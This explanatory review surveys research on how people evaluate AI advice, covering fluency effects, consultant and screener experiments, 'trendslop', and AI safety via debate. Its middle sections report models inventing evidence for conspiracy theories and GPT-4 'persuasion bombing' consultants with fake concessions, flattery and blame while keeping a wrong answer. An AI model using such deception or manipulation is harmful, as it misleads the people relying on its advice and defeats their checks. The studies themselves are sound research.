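Later experiments found little support for a related claim, that a picture of a brain makes the text beside it more credible. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original results, the estimated effect was close to zero.

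Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, asked 322 people to rate explanations and found that extra length and irrelevant neuroscience each made them more satisfying. Another 255 people compared good and bad explanations side by side. They could generally pick the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people also prefer explanations with more causes, and explanations that include an empty label for the thing they explain. If an AI attributed reoffending to "recidivist tendencies", some readers might feel that it had explained reoffending when it had only renamed it.

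In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025), people read language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People also generally overestimated how often the models were right. They became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. Developers could therefore fix part of the problem by changing how models present their answers, if a model's internal confidence is a good guide to whether its answers are right.

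Psychologists call the ease with which people take something in "processing fluency", and it can make a claim seem truer. In 1999 Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to judge the easily legible ones true. Readers who know a subject well have better evidence to go on, but a minister reading about an unfamiliar policy often lacks that knowledge.

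### When an AI argues for something false

These experiments mostly used puzzles and short texts, whereas a language model can hold a conversation, answer objections and produce as many supporting facts as its reader wants. If true claims were easier to argue for, they would have a truth advantage, meaning that arguing for a true claim would persuade people more than arguing equally hard for a false one.

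Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, looked for this advantage in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each to talk with a model that argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check in the first three experiments classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

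The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

When models were free to lie, the true side was not consistently more persuasive than the false side. For GPT-4o, the rise and the fall were so similar that the difference could easily be chance, and among the newer models the false side sometimes did better. A participant who noticed that the AI had shifted her view by 13 points could have inferred almost nothing about whether the shift was towards the truth.

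One participant thought it 49% likely that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Standard GPT-4o agreed with the theory and made up evidence for it, and the participant's rating rose to 99%. In a second conversation, the model rebutted the false claims, which brought the rating down to 10%.

Participants did not seem to notice anything wrong with the false side. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84), said it gave them more new information, and thought it was about as unbiased as the other side. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. When the paper pooled all four experiments, however, the models that argued against the theories got slightly better ratings, so people may not generally prefer the misleading AI, but their ratings would still be a poor way to detect it.

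Costello and colleagues think the models persuade by supplying many relevant facts, or things that look like facts, which people cannot check during a conversation. GPT-4o's conversations contained about a dozen checkable claims on average, and the median conversation lasted between five and six minutes. The difficulty of checking would explain why the result differs so much from the puzzle experiments. Someone who reads in a puzzle that Paul is looking at Linda has all the facts and only has to check the logic, but someone who reads that a laboratory found aluminium in rainwater has to take the finding on trust.

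In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. So arguments for the truth may be more likely to change minds by a large amount, even if the average change is equal. A minister usually needs to be more than slightly convinced before she reorganises a public service, and requiring that much conviction might filter out more bad arguments than good ones. But this is a guess from one pattern, which Costello and colleagues looked for only after seeing the results.

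People were also more careful in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Among people who heard the case against their theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points. The case for a theory raised that share much less, by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, even though those models had changed private beliefs a great deal. Having to defend a plan in public might make an official more careful too, although the experiment did not test that.

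After the first experiment, the researchers warned everyone whom the AI had misled that it might have used false information, and a model then rebutted its claims one by one in a new conversation. Belief fell by 19 points and ended nearly 6 points below where it had started. But the correction was immediate, and the model had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to find the lies. A minister who has heard a misleading case for a policy will often have nobody who can correct it this way.

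Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced the share of false claims in its arguments for the conspiracy theories from 23% to 6%. Those arguments also had about two thirds less effect on belief, while its arguments against the theories stayed about as persuasive as before. In some conversations, it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. GPT-5.2 mostly behaved this way without the instruction. It complied with requests to promote a theory only 21% of the time, and when it was told to promote one, people's belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average.

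These results show that a developer can build an advisor whose persuasiveness depends more on whether its claims are true, but not that a reader can tell from the conversation whether she has such an advisor. The instruction also relied on the model's ability to distinguish true claims from false ones. That ability is plausible for well-known conspiracy theories, which people have debunked many times, but less so for predictions about a new policy's effects.

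Even accurate claims can mislead. When GPT-4o obeyed the instruction and still argued for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. Across the first two experiments, the quarter of misleading conversations whose claims were most accurate still raised belief by about 11 points. The models chose suggestive facts and left out the context, which researchers call paltering and which checking each citation would not expose.

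In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (Danry et al., 2025), people judged whether news headlines were true and then saw an AI's verdict with its reasons. Deceptive explanations changed their minds more often than honest ones, but people found an explanation less credible when its reasons did not logically support the verdict. This fits the contrast between the puzzles and the conspiracy theories. Readers can sometimes notice bad logic, but a competent deceiver can avoid bad logic by inventing facts that support the conclusion.

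### Looking it up

A reader who cannot judge an AI's facts can try to check them. Early evidence suggested that people and models might do well together. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while talking to a language model, and the pairs outscored both the people and the model working alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information.

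Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found a less flattering possible explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. On MMLU, a set of exam questions about factual knowledge, people who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this does not prove that questioning the model hurt. On QuALITY, which asks about long stories that participants had no time to finish, they could seldom have used that strategy, and the length of the conversation made no significant difference.

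A person can score higher than either she or a model would alone, without judging the model's arguments, by answering the questions she knows and copying the model on the rest. Suppose she knows the answers to 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If she guesses the rest, she gets about 65 right. A model that is right 70% of the time on every kind of question gets 70. If she answers the 30 herself and copies the model on the other 70, she gets 30 + 49 = 79. If she knows none of the answers, as with most strategic advice, the same strategy gets 70, which is no better than the model alone.

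In the first of their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult two-option questions with GPT-3.5. The model was right 75% of the time and the people who used it were right 69%, so their judgement made the answers worse than the model's own.

In the main experiment, people had more time and better tools. The researchers recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. The researchers had told them that the AI was usually but not always correct, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

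After this research, the participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to research. They would have done as well by accepting all of the AI's answers. On questions where the AI was wrong, the research made them more confident in its answer.

Participants could still partly tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. A supervisor could use that difference by asking people how sure they are instead of only whether they agree.

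The participants' accounts suggest why. One wrote that no information had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be correct. Finding no contradiction is some evidence for an answer, but its strength depends on how much more often the search would find one for a wrong answer than for a right one. Suppose that a novice's research turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and, through misunderstanding, for 5% of right ones. If she starts out 75% confident, finding nothing should raise her confidence only to 78%, and finding a contradiction should lower it to 43%. Averaged over wrong answers, her confidence should fall to about 71%. In the experiment, confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing or to whatever seemed to agree with the AI. The twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong may also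 have been unusually misleading.

The AI's suggestions for research did not help, partly because many were poor. When the AI had answered a question wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested simple methods on people without the relevant training, and that experts might do better. A minister usually has officials who know the subject, although she may have asked the AI because those officials did not know the answer.

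### Friendly chatbots and confident answers

People's willingness to look for flaws also depends on how they see the advisor. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion, but some participants thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were more likely to change their minds.

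Tomaino's explanation for why people yield more to an AI is that they see little point in arguing with something they don't expect to persuade. If Mercier and Sperber are right that disagreement makes people evaluate arguments well, this is a serious weakness, because a listener who doesn't object never hears how badly the advisor would have answered. However, the topics had no right answer, so the experiments don't show whether people judge an AI's arguments less accurately.

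In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people found false health information more credible when the chatbot giving it was more conversational, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The 477 participants thought they were testing a new health assistant. It gave each of them wrong information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

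Some participants could also click a button to verify the answer, and nearly half of them did. Trust fell among those who clicked, while a small warning icon did not reduce trust. Some of them may have clicked because they were already suspicious, so the button probably caused only part of the drop. The button also led to evidence about an established medical question, which would not be possible for a forecast of what a new probation system will do.

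Before judging an argument, a reader has to be willing to say that she does not know whether its conclusion is right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this willingness with 3,132 people. The AI gave brief, confident answers without arguing for them, so the experiments tested how people respond to answers, not arguments. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

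In one experiment, people who could consult an AI declined to answer 3% of the time, compared with 44% for people without it. When no money was at stake, people with the AI were right 9.2% of the time and people without it 27.5%, so some of those with the AI must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. People with the AI were also far more confident, at 76 out of 100 compared with 30.

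Film trivia is an extreme case, since people had little reason to care and the AI was almost always wrong. Following an advisor that is usually right is generally sensible. The researchers raised the stakes a little by paying ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten cents for each wrong one, and they reminded people of this before every question. People then consulted the AI less, and accuracy among those with access to it rose from 11% to 16%. They also said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people without the AI, with the same payments, said it 41% of the time.

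## What happens when professionals judge AI reasoning about business and research decisions?

Most of the experiments so far tested students or members of the public on puzzles, exam questions and rumours. A government or company can instead ask professionals to judge an AI's advice, and a few studies have tested consultants, innovation screeners and researchers on tasks much like their own work. The professionals did not reliably do better. These studies are also harder to interpret, because the standard for good advice is often somebody's opinion.

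### Better writing, worse answers

In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) took part in an experiment with GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report that 373 of them worked on a business case like those BCG uses in job interviews. Each had to tell the chief executive of a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential for growth, and how to improve that brand. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete, and notes from interviews with company insiders that contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong if a consultant only pasted in all the material.

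One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

| Group | Chose the right brand | Average rating of the written case (1–10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

The ratings came from business students and from BCG consultants who had not taken part. They scored how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was right. The groups with better-written recommendations were wrong more often. (The difference between the two GPT-4 groups' accuracy could be chance, so the training may not have done any harm.)

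Without AI, recommendations of the right brand averaged 5.95 for quality and recommendations of a wrong one averaged 5.33, so quality was a weak sign of being right. GPT-4 raised the scores of wrong recommendations by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points. A wrong recommendation written with AI would score about 7, a point higher than a right one written without it. Across all three groups, right and wrong recommendations both average an estimated 6.6 or so, so an executive who didn't know who had used AI could not have picked out the right ones by how good they sounded.

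These figures are rough, because only about 20 consultants without AI chose a wrong brand. The raters were also scoring the reasoning and presentation, and might have been more critical if asked to find the wrong answers. Since the researchers chose a case that would mislead GPT-4, the experiment doesn't show how often AI makes consultants' advice worse.

The other 385 consultants worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, a task the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. Those who had GPT-4 finished about 12% more of the questions, worked about 25% faster, and got scores 30% to 34% higher from human graders. Nobody made or sold the shoes, so the scores measure only how good the work seemed to graders, and the brand case shows that AI can improve that impression without improving the answer. When design students with footwear experience rated the shoe ideas for creativity, AI users' ideas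 scored only 12% to 14% higher. People who know a field may be less impressed by AI's work in it, but the comparison is loose because the students' ratings covered only the first of the 18 questions.

### When consultants questioned the answer

The consultants could have caught GPT-4's mistake by questioning the model. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when BCG consultants tried this on a case about a fictional company's clothing brands. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies to 72 consultants who tried to check its recommendation.

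*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants, the same number who had GPT-4 in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' brand case. The 72 were therefore probably the consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answer. If so, about 70% of those with GPT-4 never seriously challenged it.

The researchers found that GPT-4 defended its answer in three stages, which they call "persuasion bombing". When a consultant first asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, the model gave more statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. If the consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and transparency, but still recommended the same brand. After further questions, it combined more tactics, making claims about its credibility, restating its logic and building rapport.

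Some of GPT-4's replies looked like concessions. It would apologise for an error and then describe it as minor, or tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" without changing its conclusion. It also blamed the consultants, for example by apologising for "the confusion" and adding that they did not seem to have provided any financial data. A consultant who took apologies and calculations as signs that GPT-4 had honestly reconsidered its answer would have been misled.

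People question an advisor because they expect a wrong argument to hold up less well than a right one. If a model can answer every objection whether it is right or wrong, surviving questioning is no evidence that its argument is right. But the study cannot establish that GPT-4 behaves this way, because it followed one case in which the model tended to be wrong. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare these replies with GPT-4's replies to people who challenged a right answer. A good advisor who is right should also offer more evidence when challenged, and should not change the recommendation just because the client is unhappy.

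Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, similarly objects that a business student might defend an answer against a professor's expert judgement. He also doubts that the case has a correct answer at all. This doubt seems weaker, since 84% of the consultants who worked on the brand case without AI reached the answer its designers intended. Consultants with similar training could share a mistake, but the materials evidently led most of them to the same brand.

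It is also unclear how many consultants gave in, because MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says only that the flood of unrequested data "could overwhelm" users and convince them to override their own judgement. GPT-4 users were less accurate in the brand case, which fits that account. But they also finished sooner than the people without AI, which fits a simpler explanation, that many of them accepted the first answer they got.

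GPT-4 is now an old model, and developers have changed how they train models since 2023. Newer models may defend their answers less persistently, or they may accept any objection. Readers need a model that changes its answer when an objection is good and keeps it when the objection is bad. A consultant can test for this by raising one objection she knows is sound and one she knows is mistaken. If the model changes its answer both times or neither time, she can learn little from its responses to her other objections.

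### Do the reasons improve the decision?

Participants in the BCG experiment saw GPT-4's recommendations and arguments together, so we cannot tell how much the arguments added. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Their 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage innovations, either without AI, with only an AI's recommendation, or with a recommendation and the reasons for it.

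*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a global health equity challenge for which MIT Solve, a platform for entrepreneurs who work on social problems, had invited solutions. Seventy-two experts and 156 community volunteers decided whether each submission met the minimum standard for the next round. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each one and, in one condition, also gave a rationale.

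Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended than screeners without it, especially when it recommended rejection. They made better decisions than screeners without AI, whether or not they saw reasons for its recommendations. Adding reasons made them rely on the AI more but did not improve their decisions further.

This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes to judge AI advice by its reasoning. If the reasons had helped screeners tell good recommendations from bad ones, the screeners should have made better decisions by following more of the good ones and fewer of the bad ones.

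Finding no improvement is a bad sign, because persuading people to follow a usually correct AI more often should improve their decisions somewhat. As an invented example, suppose the AI is right about 75 innovations out of 100, and reading its reasons leads screeners to follow ten more of its recommendations. In a choice between pass and fail, each extra right recommendation they follow removes a mistake and each extra wrong one adds a mistake, so the total stays the same only if five of the ten are right and five are wrong. The reasons would then have persuaded screeners to follow an additional 7% of the right recommendations (5 of 75) and 20% of the wrong ones (5 of 25), which is three times the rate. However, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

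Lane and colleagues found that people followed the AI more when its account was persuasive and when its assessments on different criteria were consistent. Consistency is weak evidence that the assessments are correct when one model wrote them all, because the model can easily describe a proposal it rejects as weak on every criterion.

The benchmark in this study is expert opinion, not whether the innovations later succeeded. Expert opinion is probably a fair guide to whether an application is complete and relevant, but it is less reliable for unusual ideas, which may look bad to experts and still work. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that the AI's reasons led screeners to reject more unconventional solutions with high potential. If so, the mistake would be hard to notice, because the people running a programme usually never learn what a rejected idea would have achieved.

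A minister may be wrong to rely on the reasons an AI gives for its advice. Knowing what the AI recommended improved the screeners' decisions, by the experts' standard. A minister might also benefit from the recommendations of an AI with a good record on similar decisions, even if she never read its arguments, but no such record exists for most strategic advice.

### Research plans before and after someone tries them

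Funders have to judge a research plan before anyone knows whether it will work. Some plans are small enough that people can carry them out afterwards and check the judgements. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, for example to make their answers less biased or more accurate.

In an earlier study, expert reviewers scored research ideas that had not yet been tested. Experts had written some of the ideas, and an AI system built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others. The reviewers preferred the AI's ideas. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an idea on a topic of their choice without revealing its source. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got one from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper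 on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
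| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On the scale for finished projects, an effectiveness score of 6 means a method was noticeably better than existing ones on some tests, 5 means mixed results, and 3 means it was mostly no better. The reviewers had therefore expected the AI's ideas to bring a noticeable improvement, but on average the results were between mixed and mostly no better. A committee that chose ideas by the scores they received before the ideas were tried would have preferred the AI's, and would probably have gained nothing from that choice.

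The AI ideas' effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points, compared with 0.05 for the human ideas, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. It is much less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. Their final score was 4.78, compared with 4.13 for the AI ideas, and if each idea counts once, that difference could easily be chance. The difference is statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but counting each idea once is safer because the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

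The reviewers overrated the AI's ideas partly because they had only a proposal and often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a paper's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out", but still had to score the idea. Reviewers of the finished work could see the results. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, badly chosen measures and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

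Some of those problems only became visible when someone ran the experiments, but a careful reader could have found others in the proposal. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. Others promised expensive work that was unlikely to happen. Six AI ideas included evaluations by people, but the researchers who carried out the ideas used automatic evaluations instead. A reviewer of one of these ideas had said that its analysis with native speakers could be "a major contribution". Leaving out these six ideas did not change the main result, so unrealistic promises explain only part of the fall. Still, an AI can easily add an impressive study or consultation to a plan, so a reader should ask who will pay for it.

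The reviewers were roughly right about how effective the human ideas were as a group, since the average effectiveness score hardly changed, but they had almost no success in identifying the good ones on paper. The correlation between an idea's expected and final effectiveness, which would be 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing, was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was −0.32, so the ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to get lower final excitement scores.

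These correlations are imprecise because there were so few ideas. For the effectiveness of AI ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Four or five reviewers can also disagree a lot about the same paper, and this noise makes any prediction look less accurate. The study is therefore consistent with reviewers having some skill, but not with their having a lot.

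There are other reasons for caution. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish, mostly for personal reasons. Those who carried out AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for those who carried out human ideas, although reviewers thought both groups had followed the original ideas about equally well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models may produce better plans but also more convincing proposals, so the gap between how good ideas look on paper and how well they work could grow or shrink. The later scores are still opinions, but the reviewers who gave them had seen experimental results, which makes the scores much closer to an outcome check.

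The researchers needed about 4,400 hours of expert work to test 43 small ideas. Nobody could do the same for 43 probation reforms, but a ministry could pilot one. These results suggest that an AI's plan may need a pilot even when experts prefer the written proposal.

### Advice that follows fashion

An AI might also recommend the same thing to everyone and argue for it differently each time. Levina uses "trendslop" to mean language models' tendency to recommend fashionable strategies whatever the context (*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*).

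Levina and two colleagues presented models with choices that companies often face, such as whether to favour long-term or short-term growth and whether to use technology to replace workers or to help them. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. The researchers expected the choices to vary if the models were responding to the details of each situation, but the models mostly chose the same side. A social media post quoted in IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* summed up the advice as "Differentiate. Collaborate. Think long-term. Augment."

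The preference often persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons first. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, detailed descriptions of the company reduced it only modestly. The researchers think the preference comes from training text, where words like "augmentation" have good associations and words like "commoditization" have bad ones.

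This shows that the advice is uniform, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad, because the study had no independent standard for which choice was right in each scenario. Perhaps most companies should think about the long term and help their workers instead of replacing them, in which case always giving that advice would usually be right.

Varied advice helps only if it reflects the differences between companies. Otherwise, it could even be worse than giving every company the same advice. Suppose helping workers is better than replacing them at 80 companies out of 100. An AI that recommends helping workers to all 100 is right 80 times. An AI that recommends it to 80 companies chosen at random, and replacement to the other 20, is right only about 68 times (64 in the first group and 4 in the second).

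However, if the AI would have told any company to help its workers rather than replace them, its recommendation is no evidence about what a particular company should do (the likelihood ratio is 1) and should not change the managers' minds. They may become more confident anyway, because the AI's argument will mention their products, staff and competitors. The researchers warn that a model can sound closely tailored to a company while steering it towards the same few trends. The 20 companies that should replace workers would each get a well-written, seemingly tailored argument for the wrong choice.

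Advice that would be right for one company can also be wrong if all its competitors get it. If one of a town's ten hotels moves upmarket, it may find customers whom the others neglect. But if an AI gives all ten the same advice, the hotels that follow it will compete for those customers and leave the market for cheaper rooms to any that don't.

Forcing the models to choose between two options may have exaggerated the problem. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both. That might be sensible for a company that can do some of each, or it might be a way to avoid a hard decision. A better test would use cases where experts had agreed in advance that the unfashionable option was right, and count how often the models still recommended the fashionable one.

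*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used data from a startup accelerator and a startup competition, and found that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. This is compatible with trendslop, because entrepreneurs and investors follow fashions too. An AI that has learned what is fashionable might write plans that they like, and might agree with their ratings. Matching them would then show that the AI is about as good as they are, which is useful to know, but investors back many companies that fail.

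A company can test whether an AI's advice depends on the company's circumstances, even if it doesn't know which strategy is right. It could describe its real situation in one conversation and reverse the facts that should matter most in another, for example by saying that customers care only about price when they actually care about service. If the AI makes the same recommendation and changes only its reasons, the facts about the company probably had little influence on the recommendation.

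## Do people judge better when two AIs argue against each other?

A minister with one AI advisor has to think of every objection herself. She could instead have a second AI argue against the first, and then she would decide which is right. Researchers call this debate. People have usually judged better after a debate than with a single advisor. The benefit varies a lot, and it seems to depend on whether the debaters can show the judge evidence she can trust.

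### The rules of a debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through debate on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One AI's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The debates take place during training, and afterwards the AI can answer questions without debating. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the proposal as a scheme for safely getting advice from highly capable AI.

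Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge who asks two AIs where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If the judge had stopped the debate after Alice's objection, she would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate should therefore continue until one of the AIs has nothing left to say that could change her mind, even if she already feels sure.

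The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an AI's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose anything else. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

They also proved a mathematical result about how much a debate could achieve. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, and the judge has time to check only one number. Bob thinks the total is wrong, so Alice has to say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her total is wrong and the two figures add up to it, at least one of the figures must be wrong too. Bob picks that half, and Alice has to divide it again. After about twenty rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.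 A false total always loses if Bob plays well. (The true total is 78,498, and if Alice had given that and answered honestly, Bob could never have found a false half.)

The general result concerns a judge who can only do quick calculations. With one advisor, she can also settle problems whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies them. With two debaters who both play perfectly, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. This class includes finding the best move in many board games, where nobody could examine every continuation but a novice can see who won at the end.

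Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because the judge in the theorem is an algorithm that never makes mistakes and the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes the assumption of unlimited computing power for some problems. It shows that where suitable debate rules exist, the side with the right answer can expect the higher score even if it has limited computing time. But real judges make mistakes, and a dishonest debater might exploit those mistakes or make the argument too complicated for anyone to find the flaw.

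A debate also has to reach something that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Two AIs that disagree about paying probation companies by results might narrow their dispute to what a contract says, which a minister could check by reading it. She could not check their claims if the dispute came down to whether reoffending will fall.

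"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with simple evidence that the debaters could not fake. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and two AIs competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Two advisors or one

To find out whether the second AI helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer. They choose that answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one about half the time. The judge can usually ask the consultant questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy to represent the worst case of training an AI on human approval, where people cannot tell true answers from false ones.

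The experiments also need debaters who know more than the judge and questions whose answers the researchers know. Many use QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories that Recchia and colleagues re-examined. The debaters read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. General knowledge hardly helps her because the story is fiction. She therefore depends on the debaters much as a minister depends on an AI that has read far more than she has.

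Hiding the text from the judge simulates a gap in knowledge but not a gap in intelligence. The judge could answer the questions herself if she had time to read the story, but a minister might read everything her AI advisor had read and still be unable to follow its reasoning.

### Early failures

The first tests with QuALITY found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers read stories and wrote short arguments for right and wrong answers, each with up to three passages from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question, far too little time to read a story of about 5,000 words. For some questions they saw only the story, for others they also saw the selected passages, and for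 the rest they saw the passages and the arguments.

The passages made the workers more accurate, but the arguments brought no further improvement. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted the arguments. Workers who said they had read the arguments did no better than those who had ignored them.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments to test whether the earlier arguments had failed because neither writer could respond to the other. People still did about equally well with and without the arguments. The time limit may have been part of the problem, although in pilot tests for the first study, giving people 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference.

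### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues gave judges as much time as they wanted and recruited better debaters. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges never saw the story, but the software highlighted genuine quotes, so debaters could not pass off invented ones. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

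Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. If judges were equally accurate in both settings, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began and the group of participants changed over time.

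Consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. If consultants were honest exactly half the time, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of right answers. Consultants would then have been 2.2 times as likely to convince a judge when they were right as when they were wrong. If you started out 50% confident in an answer, learning that a consultant had convinced the judge of it should raise your confidence to 69%. Learning that a debate had convinced the judge should raise it to 84%.

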